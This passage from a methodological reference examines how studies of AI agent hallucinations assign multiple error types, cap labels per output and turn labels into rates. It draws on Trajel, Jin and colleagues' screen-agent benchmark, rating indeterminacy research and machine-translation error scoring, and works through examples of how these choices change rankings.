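Equal fractions are simple, and they make the type rates add up to the any-type rate. The rule goes back to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats possibilities as equally probable when there is no reason to prefer one. Couso and Dubois object that the result depends on how one describes the possibilities. In the vaguer "Layers" case, splitting the error equally among attribute, relation and context gives each one third. But attribute and relation are perception types and context is a reasoning type, so one could also split the error equally between perception and reasoning first. Context then gets one half and the other two get a quarter each, though the evidence about the click is the same.

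An equal split can also hide ignorance. Dubois points out that a uniform distribution looks the same whether it describes something known to be random or something nobody has any information about. Readers could not tell from a published rate of 25% for type A whether researchers had confirmed that half of the ambiguous errors were A or had no idea how many were.

Dividing ambiguous errors in proportion to the clear cases uses more of the data, but ambiguous errors may differ from clear ones. In the "Layers" cases, a correct description of the button rules out an attribute error. If agents with brief reasoning are also more likely to misread buttons, attribute errors will be more common among the ambiguous cases than among the clear ones, and this method will undercount them.

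Annotators can base their probabilities on the details of each case. An annotator might think that a click just beside a button was probably a positioning error and that a click far from it probably was not. The resulting rates are right only if the probabilities match how often each type really occurs. That is hard to check when the type depends on a hidden cause, because the annotators never find out whether they were right.

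### What annotators' votes leave out

One way to get probabilities is to have several annotators each choose one type and use the vote shares. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, show why this can mislead. They study tasks with "rating indeterminacy", where a rater may consider more than one answer correct. They compare forced choice, where each rater picks one option, with response sets, where each rater picks every option that seems reasonable.

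Suppose 100 annotators have to label the slider error as either attribute or relation, and they split evenly. Half of them may think only attribute fits, and the other half only relation. Or they may all think both types fit, and each picked one at random. The votes are the same in both cases, but half of the annotators accept the attribute label in the first case and all of them do in the second.

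In an earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan and colleagues derive this loss of information from a model of how people rate an item:

O = F(Eθ).

θ is the distribution of response sets that raters would give if they worked carefully, and E describes their slips. F gives the probabilities with which they reduce a set to a single option when forced to choose, and O is the distribution of votes that researchers see. Guerdan and colleagues prove that even without slips, researchers cannot recover θ from O unless the task has a separate option for every admissible response set. A yes-or-no question would need a third option, such as "maybe", that raters always choose when they find both answers reasonable.

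In their simulations, forced choice gives lower estimates of how common a property is than response sets do. This is because a rater who accepts both "yes" and "no" always counts towards "yes" in response sets but only sometimes under forced choice.

Whether the lower estimate is wrong depends on how the labels are related. In the 100-output example, forcing one label per output makes the two type rates add up to 40%. If the 10 double-labelled outputs contain shared errors, that total is too low, because the correct rates are 30% and 20%. If they contain "or" errors, 40% is the correct total, and counting both labels in full would overstate it. Guerdan and colleagues treat careful response sets as the ground truth, which suits shared errors better than "or" errors. Their raters mark every reasonable option without indicating whether several apply or they cannot tell which one does. A response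 set can therefore be as ambiguous as Jin and colleagues' label sets.

A case study by Guerdan and colleagues shows that the choice of AI judge can depend on information nobody recorded. They used Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments that people rated for toxicity. The available data combine "not toxic" and "hard to say", so they had to assume what share of the raters in this group would also have accepted "toxic". Of five AI judges, Claude Sonnet 3.5 agreed best with the human decisions when the assumed share was 20% or less, and Mistral Small did when it was 30% or 40%. The final version of the study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. In it, judges selected using forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than judges selected using response sets.

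### Learning from sets of candidates

Machine-learning researchers have studied "or" labels for more than twenty years, because people often find it easier to narrow down the options than to pick one. *From Weakly Supervised Learning to Active Learning* (2022) lists the field's many names, including partial labelling, superset learning and learning with candidate labelling sets. The goal is to train a classifier to predict a single label from examples that each come with several candidates.

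This can work because different examples rule out different answers. Suppose annotators give one bad click the candidate labels attribute and relation, and a very similar click the candidates relation and context. If both clicks had the same cause, it must be relation. One training rule, the infimum loss, penalizes a prediction only for its distance from the nearest candidate, so a model that predicts relation for both clicks gets no penalty.

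Such methods need assumptions about how the candidate sets are produced. The key assumption, given in *Learning with Proper Partial Labels* (2021), is that the set always contains the true label. Hallucination labels could violate this assumption if annotators overlook a type, or if four types are plausible but the protocol allows only three.

*Provably Consistent Partial-Label Learning* (2020) adds the assumption that every candidate set containing the true label is equally likely. This would be the case if a system drew sets of labels at random and kept a set only when a person confirmed that it contained the correct label. With Jin and colleagues' eight types, candidate sets would then contain about four and a half types on average (calculated for this reference), which is more than their protocol allows. Their sets are also far from random, since attribute, relation and context appear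 together as plausible explanations for a bad click.

The field has a similar confusion between "or" and shared errors. *Progressive Identification of True Labels for Partial-Label Learning* (2020) contrasts partial-label learning, where exactly one candidate is true, with an older approach called multiple-label learning, where any candidate is acceptable. The training data look the same in both, so researchers have to know which problem they are solving. For the "Layers" button, a classifier should try to find the one true cause, whereas for the slider either label would be correct.

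### Why a plain list is not enough

Jin and colleagues' protocol distinguishes "and" from "or", but their formal notation for the benchmark defines each correct answer as a set of types, with no way to record which relation applies. The figure captions for both "Layers" cases and the slider case join the types with "&", although the text describes the label in the vaguer "Layers" case as disjunctive. Someone who saw only the captions would think that all three cases had the same relation.

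The prompt for their AI judges creates a related problem. If an output contains several hallucinations, the judge has to report the first one it encounters. That instruction makes sense for an "and" case, where the errors occur in different places, but not for a shared error, where two types apply to the same error and neither comes first.

Marking the location of each error solves part of the problem. *HalluScope* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a separate project on models that answer questions about images, tags each hallucinated span of text with one of 12 types. Its prompt includes the sentence "The bright red sports car is parked near a lake," with "bright red" tagged as a color error, "sports" as an object error and "parked near a lake" as a spatial error. The tags show three errors in three places, so the format records the "and" relation without a special field.

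The format cannot record the other two relations. Each tag has one type, and tags may not overlap or sit inside one another, so annotators must choose a single type for a shared error or an "or" error. Jin, Huang and colleagues report that people who checked the labels usually agreed on whether a span was hallucinated but sometimes disagreed about its type, such as whether a wrong number was a numerical-attribute error or a calculation error. The model might have misread the number in the image or made an arithmetic mistake, which looks like an "or" case.

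Spans do not give an objective count of errors either. The rules require annotators to merge neighboring spans of the same type and to keep natural phrases together. "Parked near a lake" has one tag, although it claims both that the car is parked and that it is near a lake. The number of spans also reflects how the team built the dataset. The training set averages 5.1 spans per sample, but an AI model inserted errors into 47% of the samples, with instructions to add three to five different types to each.

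Detectors trained on such data also learn where its makers divided the text. Jin, Huang and colleagues reward their detectors partly for marking the right number of spans. This part of the reward is exp(−(n − m)²/m), where n is the number of spans the detector marks and m is the number in the official labels. A detector that splits the car sentence's last phrase in two, marking four spans instead of three, receives 72% of the maximum for this part.

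Agents raise further difficulties because some of their errors do not correspond to a span of text. When an agent types into a text box without clicking on it first, the mistake is a missing action. When it acts against its own reasoning, the error is a conflict between two parts of the output, each of which could be fine on its own.

### What an annotation record should contain

An annotation record could preserve these relations by having one entry for each error. Two errors would have two entries, which records the "and" relation. Each entry needs a location, a list of candidate types and, if there is more than one type, a note of whether all of them apply or only one does. The location should include the step and the part of the step, such as the thought or the action, and should allow for two places when the error is a conflict between them. This format is this reference's own proposal,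 and the table shows how it would record some of the cases above.

| Case | Entry | Location | Candidate types | How many apply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined "Back" button and forbidden command | 1 | Thought | Existence | One |
| | 2 | Action | Context | One |
| "Layers" button, named only | 1 | Thought and click | Attribute, relation, context | One, unknown which |
| Brightness slider | 1 | Click | Attribute, relation | All |
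| Chiller summary | 1 | Final step, summary | Procedural, factual | All |

The last column could also have an "at least one" option, for cases such as a click that may involve both a misread button and a misjudged position. Annotators could add a probability for each candidate and their evidence for keeping or excluding it.

An output with several errors may need more than one relation between its labels. If the agent in the vaguer "Layers" case had also invented a button elsewhere in its reasoning, the full description would be "existence, and either attribute, relation or context". Couso and Dubois represent such information as a disjunctive set of conjunctive sets. Here, the three possible sets would be {existence, attribute}, {existence, relation} and {existence, context}. A separate entry for each error holds the same information and is easier to fill in.

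Guerdan and colleagues solved this by giving raters a separate option for every admissible response set. In their simulations, one rating per item under this design was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item without it. With eight hallucination types, though, there are 247 sets of two or more types, and each would need one option for "all apply" and another for "one applies". It is more practical to have raters select the types and record in a separate field whether all of them apply or one of them does.

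Researchers could also add this field to existing datasets without relabelling every output, because only outputs with more than one label need it. In the 100-output example, annotators would need to recheck only 10.

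## Limits on the number of labels

A label cap is the largest number of labels that one output may receive. Jin and colleagues set one explicitly for their benchmark of screen-operating agents. Other studies require a single type per output, which is effectively a cap of one. Badave and colleagues set no cap for Trajel, so an output can receive all five types on their list.

### Why studies cap labels

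For every extra label, the annotator has to find evidence and rule out similar types. This work is slow and often needs experts. Trajel's reviewers spent about 8 to 12 minutes on each trajectory. Jin and colleagues built the first version of their benchmark without outside annotators because the task requires good knowledge of both the agents and the interfaces.

A cap also stops annotators from listing every type that might conceivably apply. This matters for Jin and colleagues because they use their benchmark to test AI judges, and a judge gets an item right if it names any type in the correct set:

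credibility = (items where the judge's answer is in the correct set) ÷ (all items).

The judge chooses among nine answers: the eight types and "No Fatal Hallucination". A judge that guesses at random is right 11% of the time if an item has one correct type, 33% if it has three, and 89% if it has all eight (calculated for this reference). Jin and colleagues do not give a reason for their cap on the number of labels, but without a cap, annotators who assign many types to an item could make a poor judge look reliable.

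The last reason is simpler scoring. When each hallucinated output has one label, the rates for each type add up to the overall hallucination rate. Jin and colleagues use this to measure their agents. They have each judge assign one category to each output, then add the rates for the eight types. If outputs can have several labels, the sum can exceed the overall rate because some outputs are counted more than once. Trajel has 247 labels on 225 trajectories, so its type rates add up to 110%.

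### Three labels or two?

Jin and colleagues describe their cap in two ways that disagree. Their text caps the number of labels "at 3", but the formula beside it requires

|gt| < 3,

where gt is the set of correct types for an output and |gt| is the number of types in it. Read literally, the formula allows only two. The text is almost certainly right, because their vaguer "Layers" case has three labels. They also describe a set as full at "up to 3" labels. The formula probably should have used ≤.

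A set can reach its limit of three labels after the first round of labelling, because Jin and colleagues use the judges' answers to revise it. When several judges keep failing on the same item, the annotators read the judges' reasoning and discuss whether the type the judges chose is reasonable. If the annotators all agree that it is, they add it to the set. If the set already has three labels, they instead compare the new type with each of them and decide whether to change the set.

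Jin and colleagues give no criterion for that comparison, and the effect of a swap depends on how the labels are related. If the labels mark separate errors (the "and" relation), a swap deletes the record of an error that the annotators had already confirmed. If they are possible explanations of one error (the "or" relation), a fourth plausible explanation does not make the other three less plausible, so dropping one makes the annotators look more certain than they were.

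The revisions also affect the judges' scores. Adding a label can only raise them, since answers that were right before stay right. Replacing one label with another can raise one judge's score and lower another's. Jin and colleagues call the procedure conservative because it requires unanimous agreement, and they deny that it leaks the judges' answers into the benchmark. Unanimity limits that risk, but the annotators reopen items that the judges got wrong, so a mistaken label that the judges shared could easily survive.

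### Keeping the most significant type

Studies that record only one type of hallucination need a rule for choosing when several fit. Huang, Nezafati and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Powered Multiagent Ensemble for Mitigating Hallucination*, recorded only the most significant type. They had seven language models read 200 electrocardiogram (ECG) reports, which describe recordings of the heart's electrical activity, and decide whether each indicated atrial fibrillation or flutter, two related heart rhythm disorders.

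They found 47 hallucinations. In 17, the model confused degrees of uncertainty, such as "probable" and "possible". In 16 it fabricated a fact, in 10 it misunderstood a term, and in 4 it contradicted itself. Because each case has one label, these counts convert directly into rates. The worst model had 13 hallucinations in 200 reports, or 6.5%.

Huang and colleagues do not define "significant". The rule probably favours types that seem dangerous in a hospital, such as fabricated facts, over types that look like faults of form, but the published counts cannot confirm this. Self-contradiction may come last because it is rare, or because a model that contradicts itself has usually made another error that looks worse. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing how many of the 47 cases fitted more than one type.

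### Keeping the earliest cause

Liu and colleagues choose a step first and then label it. Let y be the agent's answer and y* the correct one. Let y(t) be the answer the agent would have reached if someone had replaced step t with a correct version and let the agent continue from there. The steps that could have saved the run are

H = { t : y ≠ y* and y(t) = y* },

and the label goes to the earliest of them, min H.

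Suppose an agent plans to search for the wrong year in step 1, retrieves an irrelevant document in step 2 and draws a false conclusion from it in step 4. If correcting any one of these errors would have led to the right answer, H is {1, 2, 4} and the trajectory counts only as a planning hallucination.

This rule probably favours types that tend to occur early, such as planning, over later ones, such as misreading a result. Liu and colleagues deliberately balanced the categories in their data, so their figures can't be used to test this. Each of their 443 hallucinated trajectories has exactly one category (67 planning, 82 retrieval, 118 reasoning, 73 human interaction and 103 tool use).

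The formula can also fail to identify any step when two errors are independent. Suppose an agent misreads the question in step 2 and makes an unrelated arithmetic mistake in step 5. If step 2 is corrected but the agent still makes the arithmetic mistake, the answer stays wrong. Correcting only the arithmetic also leaves it wrong, because the agent is still answering the wrong question. H is then empty, although the trajectory contains two errors. Liu and colleagues' general principle that the initial error is the primary source would select step 2.

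Their annotators probably never face the gap in this form, because the procedure does not involve rerunning the agent. They start from worked solutions and suggested attributions written by AI models, then check whether a suspect step introduced an error or passed on an earlier one.

### Keeping the first one encountered

Jin and colleagues prompt their judges to check first what the agent claims to see on the screen and where it clicks, then its reasoning, and to report the first hallucination they encounter. An output with both a misperception and a reasoning error will therefore probably get a perception label.

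"First" could also mean first in the agent's output, but this reading probably favours perception too, since an agent is likely to describe the screen before deciding what to do. The agents that Jin and colleagues trained do this by design. Both predictions are inferences, and the benchmark cannot show how judges apply the instruction, because a judge that skips the first error and names a later one still gets full credit if the later error's type is in the correct set.

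Liu and colleagues tested a similar procedure, in which a judge receives the trajectory one step at a time and stops at the first hallucination it detects. That hallucination may not be the earliest cause. If an agent misstates a date in step 1 and never uses it, the judge should stop at step 1, but the formula skips that step because correcting it changes nothing.

Judges still found the causal step more often when they stopped early. Averaged over three models, they located it in 37% of hallucinated trajectories when they read step by step, and in 24% when they read the whole trajectory at once. Reading step by step meant processing nearly three times as much text, so a cap of one label does not always save effort.

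The chiller run has both a procedural and a factual label, and which one is kept can depend on the rule. A judge who keeps the most significant type would probably choose factual, because a baseless claim reached the user. A judge who reports the first error encountered might choose procedural, because the agent's thought refers to "the results" before its answer mentions any anomaly. If the rule is to keep the earliest cause, a judge cannot use that rule to choose between the labels, because both belong to the summarizing step, where the earliest cause is found.

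### What a cap removes from Trajel

Badave and colleagues published counts without a cap on the number of labels, so readers can calculate how many labels a cap would have removed. Their human annotators assigned 247 labels to 154 trajectories. Of these trajectories, 79 had one type and 75 had more than one. The published hallucination rate counts 153 trajectories, probably because one has type labels but an incomplete yes-or-no label. The calculations that follow were made for this reference.

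If trajectory i has kᵢ labels and the cap is c, the trajectory keeps whichever number is smaller:

labels kept = Σ min(kᵢ, c).

A cap of one label per hallucinated trajectory keeps 154 labels and loses 93. A cap of two keeps one label on each of the 79 single-type trajectories and two on each of the other 75, for a total of 79 + 2 × 75 = 229, and loses 18.

A cap of three labels per trajectory would lose between 0 and 12 labels. The exact number cannot be calculated because the published counts do not show how many trajectories have three, four or five types. A cap of two loses 18 labels. If those labels come from 18 trajectories with three types each, a cap of three loses none. If they come from six trajectories with all five types, a cap of three loses two labels from each, for a total of 12.

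| Cap | Labels kept | Labels lost | Trajectories that lose a label | Any-type rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 247 | 0 | 0 | 68.4% |
| Three | 235 to 247 | 0 to 12 | 0 to 9 | 68.4% |
| Two | 229 | 18 | 6 to 18 | 68.4% |
| One | 154 | 93 | 75 | 68.4% |

The any-type rate is the same in every row, because each hallucinated trajectory keeps at least one label under any cap.

Badave and colleagues argue that single-label classification would mischaracterize nearly half of all hallucinated trajectories. Their counts support this, since a limit of one label per trajectory removes 38% of the labels and affects 75 of the 154 trajectories. The case against a limit of two is much weaker, because that limit removes 7% of the labels and affects at most 18 trajectories. With a longer list of types, a limit of two could remove more labels. The legal benchmark has 27 types, which allows far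 more overlap than Trajel's five.

A cap of one label can also change which type looks most common. Without a cap, Trajel has 95 procedural labels, 65 factual and 49 scope. Badave and colleagues report that procedural labels occur together with factual labels 27 times and with scope labels 26 times. If the rule always keeps the procedural label, all 95 procedural labels remain, but at most 38 factual labels do. Procedural hallucinations then make up 62% of the total.

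If the rule instead prefers factual to scope, and scope to procedural, all 65 factual labels survive. A procedural label disappears whenever it occurs with either of the others. Those two pairings occur 27 + 26 = 53 times, but this counts trajectories with all three types twice. At most 18 trajectories have three or more types, so at least 35 procedural labels disappear. No more than 60 remain, or 39% of the total, and factual becomes the most common type even though the agents' behaviour is the same in both cases.

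### Comparisons between agents

A cap on labels per output removes the most labels from agents whose errors cluster in the same outputs. For example, two agents might each produce 100 outputs and receive 60 labels, one with a single label on each of 60 outputs and the other with three labels on each of 20. A cap of one label per output would remove none of the first agent's labels and 40 of the second's.

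| Measure | Spread over 60 outputs | Clustered in 20 outputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labels, no cap | 60 | 60 |
| Labels, cap of two | 60 | 40 |
| Labels, cap of one | 60 | 20 |
| Any-type rate | 60% | 20% |

If each output can have at most one label, the agent with clustered errors seems to make a third as many errors as the other agent. The average number of labels per output then always equals the any-type rate, so reporting both adds no information.

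Trajel contains a real case in which the cap reverses the order of two agents, Model_12 and Model_19, which each worked on 42 questions. Badave and colleagues identify their model configurations only by number.

| Configuration | Hallucinated trajectories | Labels, no cap | Labels, cap of one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model_6 | 22 | 28 | 22 |
| Model_12 | 30 | 44 | 30 |
| Model_19 | 27 | 51 | 27 |

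Model_19 has more labels than Model_12 without a cap, but fewer with a cap of one. The published counts are not enough to determine the order under a cap of two. The order changes because Model_12 hallucinated on more questions, while Model_19 showed more types of hallucination when it did hallucinate. Much of the difference comes from scope errors, of which Model_19 had 18 and Model_12 had 6. The samples are small, so neither ranking is secure, but a cap of one completely hides how many types occurred together.

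A cap can also distort the size of a difference without reversing it. Model_19 has 82% more labels than Model_6 when all labels count, but only 23% more with a cap of one label.

Comparing the same agent before and after training can also mislead, because removing one type of error can raise the reported rate of another. In the earlier example of 100 outputs, 20 have only label A, 10 have only label B and 10 have both. Suppose the two labels always mark separate errors. A study that records only A when both occur reports 30% for A and 10% for B. If new training then eliminates every A error and changes nothing else, the study reports 0% for A and 20% for B, so B errors appear to have doubled even though the agent makes as many as before.

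This could affect Jin and colleagues' results, since their judges probably report perception errors ahead of reasoning errors. As training removes perception errors, the judges would start to count reasoning errors that occurred in the same outputs. Jin and colleagues still report that training reduced instruction and context errors in the two agents specialized for operating screens. If the order of checking affected these results, the true reduction was probably larger than reported.

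They also found that their general-purpose model made more perception errors, while specialized models such as UI-TARS-1.5-7B made more reasoning errors. Part of this difference could come from the prompt, because the more often an agent misreads the screen, the more of its reasoning errors will share an output with a perception error and go unreported. Measuring this effect would require judges to list every type they find.

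### An older cap in machine translation

Researchers who evaluate machine translation have used a similar cap for years. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators mark errors in machine translations and give each error a category and a severity. The translators could mark at most five errors per segment, usually a sentence or so, and chose the five most severe if there were more. The cap was meant to limit the influence of long segments, which have more room for errors.

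The cap fits their scoring. The penalty is 5 points for a major error and 1 for most minor errors. A translation too garbled for anyone to pick out separate errors gets a single "non-translation" label, with a penalty of 25. Five major errors also add up to 25, so that is the worst possible score.

Freitag and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a segment with five major errors from one with more. This probably had little effect on their results. Average scores ran from 0.75 to 2.99 for English to German and from 3.43 to 5.85 for Chinese to English, which suggests that few segments came near the limit. But most of the systems they tested were among the best available. A weak system would reach the limit more often, so more of its errors would go uncounted.

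Several later projects kept the limit. The instructions in *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023) repeat it but exclude mistakes in the original text from the count. *Leveraging the Cross-Domain & Cross-Linguistic Corpus for Low Resource NMT* (2025), which covers translation between Bhili, Hindi and English, still has a strict limit of five.

The annotators for *IndicMT Eval* (2022), a dataset for Indian languages, followed a stricter rule. They marked any segment with more than five severe errors as a non-translation. A segment with five severe errors therefore has five labels, while a segment with six has only one, which doesn't identify the kinds of error. Anyone counting error types in this dataset would find fewer in the worst translations.

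Other researchers limit the score and leave the list of errors alone. In *MQM-APE* (2024), where language models mark the errors, the formula is

score = max(−25, −25 × critical − 5 × major − minor),

with each word standing for the number of errors of that severity. The score stops at −25, but every error stays on record.

The rules of WMT (2025), a machine-translation conference that runs shared evaluations, go further and set no lower limit on a segment's score, so six major errors score −30 and remain distinguishable from five. Oddly, a poor translation can then score worse than no translation, because an untranslated segment gets a fixed −25.

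Hallucination studies could also keep the full list of types for each output and apply a limit only to the figures that need one. This would add little work with AI judges, since Trajel's judge already returns a list of types. Where human annotators need a cap to keep the work manageable, they could tick a box whenever an output reaches the cap and another type still seems to fit. For Jin and colleagues' benchmark, the ticked boxes would show how often three labels were too few.

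## Turning labels into a rate

Once annotators have labelled every output, the agent studies mostly use four measures to summarize the labels. Different measures can rank agents differently on the same labels and make the same type of hallucination look rare or dominant.

### Four measures

Let N be the number of outputs, h the number with at least one label, and n(t) the number that carry the label for type t. Adding n(t) over all types gives the total number of labels, Σ n(t). Then

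any-type rate = h ÷ N

type rate of t = n(t) ÷ N

labels per output = Σ n(t) ÷ N

share of labels of t = n(t) ÷ Σ n(t).

In the earlier example, 10 of the 100 outputs had both labels. The any-type rate is 40%, and the type rates are 30% for A and 20% for B. There are 0.5 labels per output, and 60% of the labels are type A.

Labels per output equals the sum of the type rates (here 30% + 20%, or 0.5). It also equals the any-type rate multiplied by the average number of labels on a hallucinated output (here 0.4 × 1.25). An agent can therefore score badly on labels per output because it hallucinates often or because its hallucinated outputs tend to fit several types.

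None of the four measures counts errors. A label set lists each type once, so an agent that invents three buttons in one output gets one existence label. A single error that fits two types gets two labels.

Survey researchers have the same choice of measures when a question lets people check all that apply. Kent State University Libraries' *Working with "Check All That Apply" Survey Data (Multiple Response Sets)* uses a made-up survey in which 435 people are asked to tick the electronic devices they own. Six people ticked none, and the other 429 made 991 ticks in total. An analyst can divide the number of laptop owners by the number of people or by the number of ticks. Only the percentages of ticks are sure to add up to 100%. In this survey, the percentages of the 429 people who ticked something add up to 231%.

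The six people who ticked nothing may own no devices or may have skipped the question. The guide treats them as having skipped it and shows how to filter them out. Similarly, an output without labels may be clean, or nobody may have checked it. But if a hallucination study filtered out every unlabelled output, its any-type rate would always be 100%. The study therefore needs an explicit mark for clean outputs, such as Jin and colleagues' "No Fatal Hallucination" option or the separate yes-or-no label in Trajel.

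### Trajel's types under three denominators

Badave and colleagues publish the number of trajectories in which the human annotators found each type, and each type's share of the labels. The percentages in the two middle columns were calculated for this reference.

| Type | Trajectories | Share of all 225 trajectories (type rate) | Share of the 154 with any type | Share of the 247 labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
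| Procedural | 95 | 42.2% | 61.7% | 38.5% |
| Factual | 65 | 28.9% | 42.2% | 26.3% |
| Scope | 49 | 21.8% | 31.8% | 19.8% |
| Logical | 21 | 9.3% | 13.6% | 8.5% |
| Referential | 17 | 7.6% | 11.0% | 6.9% |
| Total | 247 | 109.8% | 160.4% | 100% |

The figure for procedural hallucinations is thus 42%, 62% or 38.5%, depending on the denominator. Badave and colleagues write that procedural hallucinations account for 38.5% of "identified failures". Of the hallucinated trajectories, 62% have a procedural label, but a reader could easily think the figure is 38.5% by taking a failure to mean a failed trajectory.

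Someone deciding whether to build a check for procedural errors would want the 42%, because a perfect check would flag that share of all runs. The 62% is the share of bad runs that the check would catch. The 38.5% seems less useful for practical decisions, because it describes the mix of labels and changes whenever any other type becomes more or less common. If developers eliminated every scope label and changed nothing else, procedural hallucinations would rise from 38.5% to 48.0% of the labels, even though they would still affect the same 95 trajectories.

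Shares are especially misleading in comparisons between agents. Procedural labels make up 61% of the labels for Model_6 and 29% of those for Model_17, yet the two agents have almost the same procedural type rate, 40% and 43%. The shares differ because Model_17 has many more labels of the other types.

The same problem affects the figures on where hallucinations occur. Badave and colleagues report that 47.5% of procedural hallucinations are in actions rather than thoughts, observations or responses. This is 57 of 120 marked locations, but only 95 trajectories have a procedural label, so some of them must have more than one location marked. The 57 marks on actions could come from as many as 60% of the procedural trajectories. The published counts do not give the exact percentage, which would be useful to a developer who plans to check every action before the agent carries it out.

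The study's denominator also varies between 224 and 225 trajectories. The published any-type rate (153 of 224, or 68.3%) leaves out the trajectory with the incomplete yes-or-no label, but the type counts cover all 225. In the comparison with the AI judge, which uses 224, the scope count is one lower, at 48, and the other four counts are unchanged. The extra trajectory therefore has only a scope label. Counting it as hallucinated gives 154 of 225, or 68.4%. The change in denominator barely affects the rate, but it explains why the published tables do not quite add up.

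### Working back from type rates

Some studies publish type rates without an any-type rate. For two types, the missing figure follows from the inclusion–exclusion principle:

rate of A or B = rate of A + rate of B − rate of both.

The last term subtracts the outputs that the first two terms both count. In the 100-output example, the rate is 30% + 20% − 10% = 40%. In Trajel, procedural and factual labels occur together in 27 trajectories, so 95 + 65 − 27 = 133 trajectories have at least one of the two.

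The formula gets longer quickly as types are added. For three types, it subtracts the counts for the three pairs, then adds back the outputs with all three types, because the subtraction removed them one time too many. For Trajel's five types, it has 31 terms, one for each possible combination. Badave and colleagues publish seven of them, the five type counts and the counts for the two most common pairs. Anyone with the original labels can skip the formula and count the outputs with none of the types.

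With only the type rates, a reader can still find limits on the any-type rate:

largest type rate ≤ any-type rate ≤ sum of the type rates, or 100% if the sum is larger.

The any-type rate equals the lower limit if the other types occur only in outputs that already have the most common type. It equals the sum of the type rates if no output has two types. For Trajel, the limits are 42.2% and 100%, a range too wide to be much help. Of Trajel's six configurations, Model_6 has the fewest labels per trajectory, and its limits are 40% and 67%. For each of the other five, the lower limit is between 40% and 48% and the upper limit is 100%. All six ranges overlap, so a reader could not rank any two configurations from the type rates alone.

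The two published pair counts, 27 for procedural with factual and 26 for procedural with scope, cut the width of the possible range by more than half. If these counts include trajectories that also have other types, 65 − 27 = 38 trajectories have a factual hallucination but no procedural one, and 49 − 26 = 23 have a scope hallucination but no procedural one. At least 95 + 38 = 133 trajectories must then contain a hallucination, and at most 95 + 38 + 23 + 21 + 17 = 194 do, if none of the remaining labels overlap. The any-type rate must therefore be between 59% and 86%, a range that includes the true figure of 68.4%.

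Another way to estimate the any-type rate is to assume that the types occur independently. The chance that a trajectory avoids all five types is then the product of the chances of avoiding each one, or 26.9%, which gives an any-type rate of 73.1%. This estimate is fairly close but too high, because Trajel's labels occur together somewhat more often than independent labels would.

If procedural and factual labels were independent, they would be expected to coincide in about 27 trajectories (95 × 65 ÷ 225), which is the number observed. Procedural and scope labels would be expected to coincide in about 21, against 26 observed, a modest excess in a sample of this size. The two pairs are common mainly because procedural labels are common. Badave and colleagues take them as a sign that procedural failures often accompany other kinds, but the counts give little reason to think that procedural errors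 cause factual ones. The case for allowing several labels still holds, since the overlaps are real whatever their cause.

### Two rankings of the same agents

Badave and colleagues rank their six configurations by any-type rate. Their table also lists type counts for each configuration, so readers can calculate the number of labels per trajectory.

Model_7's any-type rate is based on 41 trajectories, but the type counts in the table add up to 247, the total for all 225 trajectories. The missing trajectory almost certainly belongs to Model_7, because the four other large configurations each have 42. The table below therefore divides Model_7's 44 labels by 42 rather than 41.

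| Configuration | Any-type rate | 95% interval | Labels | Labels per trajectory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model_6 | 52.4% (22 of 42) | 38% to 67% | 28 | 0.67 |
| Model_19 | 64.3% (27 of 42) | 49% to 77% | 51 | 1.21 |
| Model_7 | 68.3% (28 of 41) | 53% to 80% | 44 | 1.05 |
| Model_12 | 71.4% (30 of 42) | 56% to 83% | 44 | 1.05 |
| Model_16 | 80.0% (12 of 15) | 55% to 93% | 18 | 1.20 |
| Model_17 | 81.0% (34 of 42) | 67% to 90% | 62 | 1.48 |

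Model_6 is best and Model_17 worst on both measures. Model_19 has the second-lowest any-type rate but the second-highest number of labels per trajectory.

Model_19's 18 scope labels explain most of this, as they did in the earlier comparison with Model_12. Model_17 has 13, and no other configuration has more than six. Without scope labels, Model_19 would have 0.79 labels per trajectory, again the second-lowest figure. Its poor result on this measure therefore reflects one specific weakness, in keeping agents to their assigned jobs, which neither this measure nor the any-type rate shows.

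Which of the two rankings matters depends on what happens to a run that contains a hallucination. If an operator discards the run and starts again, Model_19 is slightly better than Model_12, with 27 runs to discard instead of 30. If engineers have to trace and repair each kind of fault, Model_19 probably requires more work.

The samples are too small to support most of these comparisons. The usual margin of error relies on the central limit theorem, which works well only for large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) examines how such margins fail on small benchmarks and recommends alternatives, including the Wilson score interval, a formula designed for yes-or-no outcomes. The intervals in the table were calculated for this reference with that formula. Model_6 and Model_17 are the only pair whose intervals do not overlap, and the gap between them is no more than a tenth of a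 percentage point.

Two agents can differ in quality even if their intervals overlap. Five of the configurations worked on the same 42 questions, so comparing them question by question could detect smaller differences, but this would require the individual labels. Model_16 covered only 15 questions, and its rate could be high just because those questions were hard. One more label would bring Model_16 to 1.27 labels per trajectory and move it past Model_19 in the second ranking.

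The Wilson formula does not apply to the average number of labels per trajectory, because each trajectory can have anywhere from zero to five. Estimating the uncertainty of that average requires knowing how the labels are distributed. The average is less uncertain if the 51 labels are spread evenly over the 27 trajectories than if they are concentrated in fewer of them.

The two measures can also give conflicting results for the same trajectories. Trajel's AI judge found hallucinations in 79.1% of them, well above the human figure, but it assigned 240 labels in total, compared with 247 from the humans. The judge therefore seems stricter than the humans by the any-type rate but slightly more lenient by labels per trajectory.

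### When adding up type rates is valid

Jin and colleagues can add their eight type rates into an overall rate because each judge gives every output exactly one of nine answers. Let p(t) be the share of outputs that a judge assigns to type t, and p(none) the share it marks "No Fatal Hallucination". Then

overall rate = p(1) + p(2) + … + p(8) = 1 − p(none).

No output has two types, so the sum counts nothing twice and is a true any-type rate.

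An advantage of this method is that confusion between types does not affect the total. If the judge mistakes an attribute error for a relation error, the output still counts as a hallucination, but under a different term of the sum. This is presumably why Jin and colleagues can describe the final measurement as a "binary decision", hallucinated or not, even though the judge chooses among nine answers.

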